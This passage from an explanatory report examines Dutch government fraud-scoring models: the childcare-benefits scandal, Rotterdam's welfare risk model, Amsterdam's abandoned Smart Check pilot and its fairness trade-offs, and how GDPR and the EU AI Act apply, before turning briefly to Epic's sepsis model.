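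News reports often merged these findings. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that the system still listed more than 1.4 million people with dual nationality in May 2018, and that this affected their chances of getting the benefit. But the model's citizenship input only separated Dutch citizens from everyone else, so a Dutch citizen with a second passport counted as Dutch. A second nationality could still matter when staff investigated suspected organised fraud, because they looked it up.

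The regulator's inquiry took three years, partly because the tax authority gave it wrong information. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it held no data on dual nationality and did not use nationality to select people for checks. Its benefits director admitted in April 2019 that this had not been entirely correct.

### Harm from the model, the rules and the officials

The model influenced which parents officials checked. Strict repayment rules mostly determined what happened to those parents afterwards. If a parent had not signed the childcare contract, or had paid their own share late or incompletely, the tax authority could demand the entire benefit back.

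A low-income family with childcare costs of €15,000 a year could get up to 96% of that, or €14,400, from the state and owed the remaining €600. If the parents paid only €500 of their share, they had to repay the full €14,400. A rich family with the same costs got 33.3%, so the same €100 shortfall meant repaying about €5,000. The rule harmed poor families most, whether or not a model had selected them.

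If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000, the tax authority automatically assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let the parent pay in instalments. Families lost their homes, and some marriages broke down.

Tax staff also had instructions to treat nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The tax authority kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, for which the regulator fined the finance ministry €3.7 million. A news article in the AI Incident Database reports that being on the blacklist raised a parent's score in the childcare-benefit system. Officials' prejudices could therefore affect the model even without the citizenship input.

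The tax authority also had to show that its new fraud detection paid for itself, which gave managers and staff an incentive to recover money whether or not the accusations were right.

It is unclear how many parents the tax authority investigated because of the model. Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal. If the tax authority had chosen parents at random and kept the same rules, it would still have ruined thousands of people over small mistakes, though a smaller share of them would have been foreign nationals. If it had kept the model but asked parents to repay only what they owed, the model would still have discriminated, but the harm would mostly have been suspended payments and extra paperwork. The rules probably did far more of the financial damage, while the model and the officials help explain why immigrants suffered so much of it.

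Parliament's first inquiry reached a similar view of the rules in December 2020. It called the treatment of parents an "unprecedented injustice", and the cabinet resigned the following month. In 2024, a second inquiry criticised parliament, the government and the courts for their wider handling of fraud policy. The data protection authority said that year that "very little has changed" in the government's use of algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

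### Compensation in 2026

About 70,000 people have come forward as possible victims, and the government has recognised 44,000 of them, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Recognised parents get at least €30,000 and can claim more if their losses were greater. The budget is approaching €12 billion, and the government wants to finish by the end of 2027.

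It will probably miss that date unless it speeds up. The foundation that handles many of the larger claims was completing about 300 a month in September 2026 but needed to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At 300 a month, the work would take until well into 2029. In December, the country's highest administrative court said it couldn't set a realistic deadline for late decisions on actual losses, and kept its standard order to decide within two weeks (Raad van State, *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen*, 2026).

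The number of victims is also disputed. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources say that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 parents recognised as victims were not. The government had compensated these parents because it believed the tax authority had stopped their benefit without sending a letter giving them the chance to respond. Government auditors have since confirmed that records of such letters exist and are accurate. The ministry didn't deny the figure, but said it couldn't know how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file. The 44,000 is therefore a poor estimate of how many people the tax authority harmed, and a worse one of how many the model harmed.

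The harm also reached people who had never claimed benefits. In November 2026, a court in The Hague ruled that the state had acted unlawfully towards the children of one affected mother, because it could have foreseen that years of debt collection would hurt them (Van Arendonk, 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*).

### Inside Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam began scoring its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients in 2017, using a model it had built with help from the consulting firm Accenture. According to the Pulitzer Center, Accenture promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", and a city alderman said neither the inputs nor the output was biased.

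Few outsiders get to test such claims. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine WIRED spent nearly two years asking European governments for their fraud models, and only Rotterdam handed over the model itself. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons but sent charts that summarised it. The reporters found that the code behind the charts contained the data, without names or the fraud labels. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains how they used the data.

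Rotterdam's model is a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. Each tree is a series of up to nine questions about a person, such as whether they are a woman or how long they have lived at their address, and the answers determine a number. Each new tree is trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. The model adds up the numbers from 500 trees and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The city typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores. Some had to show bank statements. Investigators went into the homes of others, where they reportedly looked through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

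Rotterdam's model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, relationships, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' subjective notes on things like a person's attitude and physical appearance. The notes are a weak basis for an accusation, since two caseworkers may describe the same person differently. For one profile that the reporters tested, having no comment about attitude on file raised the score slightly, and people with poor Dutch were less likely to have such a comment.

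To measure the effect of one characteristic, the reporters made copies of the training data and changed only that characteristic in every record. For example, they made everyone a woman in one copy and a man in another, then ran both through the model. They flagged anyone whose score would have been in the top 10% of scores in the original data.

| Change to every record | Result |
|---|---|
| Poor Dutch instead of good Dutch, on all the measures | 2.2 times as likely to be flagged |
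| Dutch requirement not passed, instead of passed 720 days ago | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Woman instead of man | 11.3% flagged instead of 9.0% |
| Parent of one child | 10.9% flagged, against 10% in the original data |
| Young instead of old | Average score of 0.56 instead of 0.45 |

Being a parent had little effect by itself, but parents were overrepresented among those flagged by a factor of about 1.7 relative to their share of the data. This was mostly due to other traits common among parents, such as having been in a long relationship. Disadvantages also added up. When the reporters changed everyone in one copy of the data to a migrant mother and everyone in another to a single Dutch man, the migrant mothers were more than five times as likely to be flagged.

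These tests show what the model responded to, but not whether it was wrong about any group. The reporters didn't have the fraud labels, so they couldn't compare error rates or check calibration as ProPublica did for COMPAS. If young people do break the rules more often, an accurate model would give them higher scores. But although age was by far the most important input, the training data gave little basis for scoring young people. Of the roughly 12,700 people in the data, only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have had about 880.

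Overall accuracy was poor. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better at finding fraud than choosing people at random. Random checks found a violation in about 21% of cases, so if the evaluation meant a rate 50% higher, about 315 of every 1,000 people the model selected would have had a violation, and the other 685 would have been investigated despite having done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called the model "essentially random guessing", which is a little harsh if those figures are right.

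"Fraud" is also too strong a word for the label. Welfare recipients have to report changes in their income or living situation, and the city counted various failures to do so as "illegality". Some of the 21% had probably just forgotten to report something.

Rotterdam had written code to test whether the model selected too many people of a certain sex, age, district or relationship status, but never ran it, as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* also notes. The city did find bias through other internal checks, and changed the inputs four times without removing the bias. It stopped using the model in 2021, after outside auditors had also criticised it. The city accepted the reporters' main findings, agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, and said it was working on a more transparent replacement.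 Amsterdam was also trying to build a fairer model.

### Fraud that nobody looked for

Rotterdam's training data contained only people whom the city had already investigated. About half of them had a recorded violation, compared with 21% in the random checks. Lenders and judges also have this selective labels problem, but a lender sees outcomes for the people it considered safe enough to lend to, rather than for those it suspected.

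The gap matters most when the city investigates different groups for different reasons. Some of Rotterdam's cases came from anonymous tips, and others from themed investigations, such as checks on all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Suppose that 20% of men and 20% of women break the rules. The city checks 100 men in a themed investigation and finds 20 violations. It also checks 100 women reported by neighbours and finds 50, because the neighbours had usually seen something suspicious. A model trained on these 200 people will predict that women are two and a half times as likely as men to break the rules, which is false even if every label is correct.

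A model trained on past checks can also influence which checks it learns from next. Rotterdam retrained its model every year with new data. In a hypothetical city with two districts, North and South, 10% of welfare recipients in each district commit fraud. The city can make 100 checks a year and starts with 60 in North and 40 in South, perhaps because of an official's hunch.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
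| True fraud rate | 10% | 10% |
| Checks in the first year | 60 | 40 |
| Cases found | 6 | 4 |
| Second-year checks, if shared out by cases found | 60 | 40 |
| Second-year checks, if all go to the district with more cases | 100 | 0 |

If the city divides its checks in proportion to the cases found in each district, the split stays at 60 to 40 on average, and each year's figures seem to confirm the original hunch. If it sends every check to the district with more cases, it finds 10 cases in North and none in South. Because nobody is checking South, the records would show no fraud there even if it doubled.

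Sharing out checks by cases found also goes wrong when the districts differ. Let s be North's share of the checks, and r and q the fraud rates in North and South. North's share in the next year is

s′ = sr / (sr + (1 − s)q)

If r = q, the rates cancel and s′ = s. If South's fraud rate is 12% and North's is 10%, the ratio of South's checks to North's grows by a fifth every year. After 20 years, South gets 96% of the checks.

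### The same loop in policing

Researchers first studied this loop in software that predicts where crimes will happen. In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied a published version of the PredPol algorithm to police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. Estimates based on a national survey showed drug use across the city, but the algorithm would have sent police mainly to a few poor, largely non-white areas where they had already made many arrests. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, despite similar drug use. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would find 20% more crime in the targeted areas and added it to the records, the algorithm's predictions favored those areas even more strongly.

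This was a simulation, and it used drug crime, which police mostly find by looking for it. Victims report burglaries regardless of where the police are, so the feedback loop should be weaker for burglary. Benefit fraud is more like drug crime, because the victim is the state, which detects the fraud only by checking.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each district. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol that district and put the ball back, adding another of the same colour if they find a crime. When the crime rates are equal, the final mix depends on the starting balls and early luck. When the rates differ even slightly, the district with the higher rate eventually gets almost all the patrols, as in the example with 10% and 12%.

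They also proposed a correction in which a crime counts less often the more likely the police were to visit the district where they found it. With two districts, each find counts with a probability equal to the other district's share of the visits. In the welfare example, North's 6 cases count for 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 and South's 4 cases count for 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, so the city would learn that the two districts are equally risky. If South's rate were 12%, its cases would count for 4.8 × 0.6 = 2.88, and the ratio of 2.88 to 2.4 equals the ratio of the two districts' rates, 12 to 10.

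The correction can't help a district that gets no checks, because there are no cases to reweight. It also assumes that the checks within a district are representative, and checks prompted by tips are not. Random checks address both problems. If Rotterdam had made 200 of every 1,000 checks at random, it would have found about 20 fewer violations, assuming a rate of 21% for random checks and 31.5% for the checks they replaced. It would also have had an unbiased estimate of the overall rate every year, accurate to within about 6 percentage points. Rotterdam did carry out some random checks, but it mixed the results with its other training data. This may have weakened any feedback loop, though nobody has shown that one developed there.

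### What the missing outcomes could be

Without random checks, an analyst can still calculate the range of possible violation rates. If a city has 30,000 recipients, investigates 1,000 and finds 315 violations, the true rate lies between 1% (if nobody else broke the rules) and 98% (if everybody else did). This range is too wide to estimate how much fraud there is, but narrower questions can have firm answers.

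*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) examines whether another rule would make fewer errors for each of two groups without widening the gap between the shares it selects, whatever the missing outcomes are. Suppose a city with equal numbers of men and women on welfare flags everyone with a certain profile, which 100 men and 100 women fit. The city has checked 90 people in each group and found that 70 of them had done nothing wrong. Even if all 10 unchecked people in each group broke the rules, at most 30 of the 100 did. Flagging everyone with the profile therefore wrongly flags at least 70 people per group, while flagging none of them misses at most 30. The city should stop flagging this profile, because that would reduce errors for both groups whatever the unchecked people did, and would leave the gap between the shares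 of men and women flagged unchanged.

If the city had checked only 10 people in each group and found 3 violations, the true number in each group could be anywhere from 3 to 93, and the argument would fail. Most of Rotterdam's recipients went unchecked in any one year, so the method might not support many conclusions there. The method also treats a needless investigation and a missed case as equally bad.

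Liu and colleagues get exact answers if they assume that checked and unchecked people with the same recorded details break the rules equally often. Tips violate this assumption, because a neighbour may know something that isn't in the file. No one has yet tried the method on real data. It could be useful to a regulator, because a public body could no longer dismiss every criticism of its model by pointing out that some outcomes are unknown.

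### Notice, reasons, human review and appeal

People in Rotterdam couldn't find out whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to a Lighthouse and WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Parents in the childcare scandal didn't know that a risk model existed. If they had been told, they could have challenged its use of nationality years earlier, though being told would not have reduced their debts.

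Explaining its decisions was probably what the tax authority could have done to help the parents most. It asked them for more evidence but often refused to say what was missing or wrong. If parents had known that the problem was an unsigned contract, they could have sent a signed one. Those who had done nothing wrong could have shown it, instead of sending every document they had without knowing what was needed.

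Human reviewers did check the parents' claims, but the review failed. Reviewers knew that a claim was high-risk but not why, so they had a reason to be suspicious but no particular fact to check. They could also label someone a fraudster over a minor error. A better review would have started from a specific discrepancy and allowed the reviewer to overlook it if it was trivial.

Parents also had a right of appeal, but the courts applied the same harsh rules. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld decisions against parents for years and changed its interpretation of the law only in October 2019. The head of the data protection authority later accused it of discrimination, as Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reported.

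Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that include suitable safeguards. On a narrow reading, Article 22 would not cover either Dutch model, because civil servants investigated the people the models selected and made the final decisions.

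The courts now read the article more broadly. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that the German company SCHUFA was making an automated decision when it produced a credit score for a bank, if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA had argued that only the bank made a decision, because the bank decided on the loan. The same year, an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled against Uber over drivers the company had removed from its app, because Uber hadn't shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic.

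On this reading, the childcare model would probably fall under Article 22, since a high score led to suspended payments before any official had found a problem. Rotterdam's model is a harder case because, although the score largely decided who was investigated, a court would have to find that the investigation itself significantly affected people. A home search seems significant enough, while a letter asking for a bank statement may not be.

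In 2025, the Court of Justice also strengthened the right to an explanation of automated decisions, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. People can ask which of their data the system used and how. The explanation can show how different data would have changed the result, but a complicated formula alone isn't enough. The reporters' test in Rotterdam did something similar, so this is feasible even for a model with 500 trees. If a company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

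None of this would have protected a parent from the rule that an unpaid €100 could cost €14,400, which a careful official would have had to apply even without a computer. Individual rights also do little about a model that selects the wrong people for investigation, even if each of them is treated politely and given a good explanation. In May 2026, a Dutch state commission on discrimination urged the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile people for fraud, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). If Rotterdam's figures are typical, replacing such a model with random checks would find about a third fewer violations for the same number of investigations.

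## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

In 2019, while Rotterdam was still scoring its welfare recipients, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model meant to avoid such failures. It would screen new welfare applications and pick out the ones that staff should investigate before paying. Over the next four years, the city consulted experts, tested the model for bias, changed it when it failed the test, and tried it on real applicants before abandoning the project.

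The project is unusually well documented because the city gave reporters access to it. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published their investigation in June 2025. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) contains the main article, and most of the figures in this section come from the methodology Lighthouse Reports published with it.

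### A model that staff could read

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every application and sends the suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who used to be a fraud investigator, told the reporters that investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted Smart Check to replace the caseworker's first screening, so that investigators would handle fewer cases and find a serious error in a larger share of them. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt, since people who receive benefits by mistake have to pay them back.

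The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Each label recorded whether a case had been "investigation-worthy", a term the city admitted was open to interpretation.

Smart Check had 15 inputs, compared with 315 in Rotterdam's model. Its inputs included the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file, and whether the applicant had applied for benefits before. The city left out sex, nationality and age. It also left out postcodes because they can be a proxy for ethnicity.

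It also chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine. Like Rotterdam's, this model learns by correcting its earlier errors, but it learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

total = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here b is a starting value and each f is the amount one input adds to or subtracts from the total. Some versions also include terms for pairs of inputs. The model converts the total to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−total), and Smart Check flagged anyone above 0.56. Suppose an applicant's total is 0.4, of which 0.3 comes from having several addresses. The score is 0.60, so the model flags the application. Without the addresses, the total would be 0.1 and the score 0.52, and the model would not flag it. An official can see exactly why the model flagged someone, which the tax authority's staff could not do in the childcare-benefits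 scandal.

A readable model can still be unfair. The curve for addresses shows that people who move often get higher scores, but it doesn't show whether migrants move more often than others.

### Sharing out wrongful investigations

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows how the first model treated people with and without Dutch citizenship, according to Lighthouse Reports.

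| | Not Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| False positive share (wrong flags among everyone in the group) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrong flags among people flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

By the first three measures, the model was biased against people without Dutch citizenship, but by the last it was biased against Dutch citizens, because flags on them were more likely to be wrong. Fairness measures conflicted in the same way in the COMPAS debate, and the city had to choose between them.

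Amsterdam chose the false positive share. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so every group should bear an equal part of that burden. They rejected the last measure because they thought it was mainly about the efficiency of the predictions.

The false positive share, which is less common than the false positive rate, equals that rate multiplied by the share of the group that doesn't need investigating. Equalising it can therefore leave groups with different false positive rates. The figures in the table imply that 40% of the non-Dutch group and 53% of the Dutch group did not need investigating. If the city had equalised the false positive share at 15%, the false positive rates would have been 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones. Both groups would have had the same number of wrongful investigations per 1,000 applicants, but a non-Dutch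 person who had filled in the form correctly would still have been more likely to face one.

The first model failed by the city's own measure. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western nationality, and men were 14% more likely than women.

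The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations seldom do before they automate a task. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction, as they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

### Reweighting the training cases

To correct the model, the team gave some training cases more weight than others. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a city has records of 400 investigations, half of them of people with a Western nationality. Investigators found 80 of the Western cases and 120 of the non-Western ones worth investigating. If nationality made no difference, there would be 100 cases for each of the four combinations of nationality and outcome, so the city weights each case by 100 divided by the actual number of cases with its combination.

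| | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 80 | 1.25 | 100 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 120 | 0.83 | 100 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 120 | 0.83 | 100 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 80 | 1.25 | 100 |

During fitting, a mistake on a case weighted 1.25 counts as 1.25 mistakes. In the weighted data, half the cases in each group are worth investigating, so inputs that merely reveal someone's nationality help the model less. Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions as these.

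Like the resampling of callback data in hiring, reweighting balances the totals without correcting any label. The weights would help undo the bias if investigators had judged non-Western people too harshly, but they would train the model to ignore a real difference if those people had in fact made more errors on their forms. The city couldn't easily tell which was true, because its records covered only people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate.

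After reweighting, people with Western and non-Western nationalities had almost the same false positive share on the test applications, and so did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But the team had corrected only for nationality, and men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew, as did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong.

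When base rates differ, an imperfect model can't satisfy all the main fairness criteria at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the problem when it describes this kind of trade-off as mathematically guaranteed.

The city was encouraged by its internal tests, which suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. It published an entry, *Researchworthiness*, in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. *Researchworthiness* states that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at judging which applications to investigate. The entry was last changed in September 2025 and lists the algorithm as out of use, but it still includes both claims, which the pilot had contradicted two years earlier.

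### The live pilot

The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the Algorithm Register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. One enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and someone from another department made the final decision. Staff had training and written instructions meant to stop them from trusting the model too much.

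Smart Check flagged more applications than the caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer. The chance that a flagged application deserved investigation barely changed. The bias had also reversed, so that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens were more likely than other applicants. The reporters found that applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, a bias the city hadn't checked for.

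It is unclear how the city compared the model with caseworkers. The article republished by the Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but according to the methodology, the model replaced the old screening, so the city couldn't compare the two during the pilot. If the methodology is right, the city compared the model with caseworkers who had reviewed different applicants earlier. That comparison is enough to show that the promised improvement didn't appear, but it could have missed a small difference in either direction.

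### Why the results changed

The extra flags are the easiest part to explain, because more than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose half of the training cases and 7% of new applications deserve investigation, and nothing else differs. In the training data, a score at the threshold of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying those odds by 7/93 gives the odds for new applicants, about 0.10, or a 9% chance. For people just above the threshold, the city would make about ten needless investigations for every justified one. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

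The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though part of it may be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. The women's rate would be about 22% higher, but the 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly −1 to +5 percentage points, so there might be no real gap. With twice as many wrong flags in each group, the same ratio would be just large enough to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the gap by nationality, which Lighthouse Reports describes as substantial.

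Another possibility is that reweighting overcorrected. The first model's gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants was 4 percentage points. If 2 of those points were a fluke of that year's applications, a correction that removed all 4 would eliminate the gap in those applications but produce a 2-point gap against Dutch citizens in the next batch. Overcorrection doesn't readily explain the change between men and women, though, because the team never corrected for sex and the gap against men remained after reweighting.

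The applicants may also have changed. The test applications dated partly from the pandemic, when different people may have been asking for help, and the pilot took place more than a year later. The reviewers may also have applied different standards, since their decisions in the pilot had real consequences and the label depended on their judgement.

It's impossible to tell from the published figures how much each of these contributed. The city couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test cases, and when it reran the reweighted model for the reporters, the results differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding would explain. The overall findings stayed the same, but the discrepancies are a reason not to read much into small changes. A longer pilot in which staff also investigated a random sample of applications would have helped. The team asked for about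 12 more months, which at the pilot's pace would have added around 6,400 applications and roughly halved the margins of error.

### Why the city stopped

The team didn't get its 12 months, because in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to defend an algorithm that had shown "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating.

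The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the council, recalled discussing whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person.

Stopping was reasonable on the evidence, even if some of the bias was due to chance. The model had failed at its main task, and further testing would have meant more needless investigations of people. But the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch citizens. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to them was also a decision. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but had postponed it several times by the time the investigation was published.

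### What welfare recipients thought

Amsterdam has a Participation Council, a committee of 15 people that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021, about two years after the design work began. The council persuaded them to use fewer inputs and to leave out age, but it objected mainly to the project itself. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It added that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate.

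The city went ahead anyway. De Koning thought the committee would never have agreed, because its members were too afraid of another scandal. That may be true, but the committee could influence only which inputs the model used, not whether the city used a model. The elected city council didn't have much say either, since its members learned of the pilot only in the month the city had planned to start it.

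The 3% figure is a weaker argument than it seems. Caseworkers were already screening every application, and the rarity of a problem can be a good reason to choose carefully whom to investigate. Until 2007, the department had visited every applicant at home. Bodaar saw Smart Check as a way to bother fewer people, and if it had worked, welfare applicants would have been among those who benefited most.

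Other objections apply however well the model worked. Henk Kroon, who helps people on welfare, worried that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" when someone needed a mistake corrected. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, argued that it was not legitimate to use past data to judge what a person would do next. He also warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unequal results for migrant women, and that the city could keep checking smaller and smaller groups without ever finishing. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

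### Would a fair model have been enough?

Most of these objections would remain even if the pilot had found the same false positive share for every group. Narayanan makes a similar point about statistical fairness when he asks whether jailing people because of a prediction would be just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS.

His argument has three parts. The first is that a disparity may be a symptom of an institutional process that is already broken, and he calls a fairness correction in that situation "a bandage for a bandage". Welfare recipients in Amsterdam complained more about benefits that lagged behind prices, constant demands for documents, and officials who distrusted them, none of which a perfectly fair Smart Check would have changed.

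Narayanan also thinks people often need an explanation, an appeal or a human who can make an exception more than they need equal error rates. Organisations are slower to provide these because they require staff, and organisations often automate decisions to save staff time. Amsterdam did better than most on procedure, with a readable model and three employees between a flag and a final decision.

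The third part is about who has the authority to decide. A model's goals have to be stated in advance, but Narayanan cites the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials usually discover what they value only by choosing between particular policies. Amsterdam's seemingly technical choice of the false positive share determined how harm would be distributed between citizens and migrants. Narayanan thinks such questions belong in democratic politics. He also wants governments to compare the cost of better predictions with the cost of helping more people. IJmker and de Zwart raised much the same questions.

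The best reply is that people are harder to inspect and correct than models. The team could measure Smart Check's bias before it affected anyone, change the weights, and measure it again. A caseworker can't forget having judged 3,400 people and then judge them again with their nationalities changed. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, asked why AI systems should meet a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. Narayanan himself accepts that bias is easier to quantify in a centralised automated system than in a traditional one.

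The investigation supports this reply up to a point. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains how the reporters tested the model on real applicants. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing the applicants' records, so the reporters wrote the tests, and city staff ran them and sent back the totals. Other public bodies could be tested this way if they cooperate and are honest. The pilot also showed that a bias can be hard to fix even when it is easy to measure.

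A stronger answer to Chen is that the city could measure its caseworkers' decisions without automating them, as it had already done once during this project. Every year, experts could recheck a sample of the decisions and publish the error rates by group, and managers could then change the instructions or training. This would be slower than changing the weights in a model, but it would provide much of the same information. Chen's reply therefore supports measuring decisions, whoever makes them, more than it supports handing them to a model. It also doesn't address Narayanan's points about institutions and authority.

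### What the EU AI Act would require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the strictest duties short of a ban on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* includes some systems that control access to essential public services in this category, and the law itself lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for benefits. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a human decision, but not if they profile people. A tool like Smart Check only recommends investigations, but it would not be exempt because scoring applicants on their assets and past addresses is profiling.

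The AI Act gives some duties to the provider, who develops a system, and others to the deployer, who uses it. A city that builds and uses its own model is both under the definitions in the amended law, which is reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

As provider, the city would have to manage risks for as long as the system is in use, which includes identifying foreseeable harms to people's rights and testing the system against measures chosen beforehand. It would also have to use data that is relevant and representative enough for the purpose, look for biases in that data, and try to correct them. Smart Check's training data might not have been representative enough, because it came from people whom caseworkers already suspected, while the model screened everyone.

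The system must also allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing it need to understand its limits, be aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and be able to overrule it or switch it off. Before first use, a public body that deploys the system must assess its effect on fundamental rights. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The city would also have to tell applicants that it was using the system.

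Amsterdam did much of this voluntarily. It carried out a human rights assessment and a data protection assessment, tested for bias, trained its staff and published a description of the algorithm. So the Act probably wouldn't have prevented the pilot's failure, though its data requirements might have exposed one of the causes earlier. The Act doesn't specify which fairness measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable, and it gives bodies like the Participation Council no veto. It would make more difference in a city like Rotterdam, which wrote a bias test but never ran it.

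None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties on risk management, data and human oversight are unchanged.

The delay happened mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. Companies and public bodies that follow these standards can presume that they comply with the matching parts of the law. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality, had appeared by the last update.

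The same regulation makes bias testing easier. Checking a model for ethnic bias can require data about people's ethnicity, which EU law strictly protects. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The regulation extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, where the use is strictly necessary and with the same safeguards.

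Public authorities have longer, until 2 August 2030, to bring systems already in use into line with the Act, unless they significantly change the design first. The new regulation keeps this deadline from the original Act but moves the cut-off for counting as already in use from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so more systems qualify. A city that started using a new fraud model in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before it had to meet the requirements.

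## The Epic sepsis model in hospitals

Amsterdam tried its welfare model on about 1,600 applications and dropped it when the results were poor. By contrast, hundreds of US hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis warning model, which came with the records software they had, when researchers in Michigan published what they described as its first independent test in 2021. The model had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases at their hospital.

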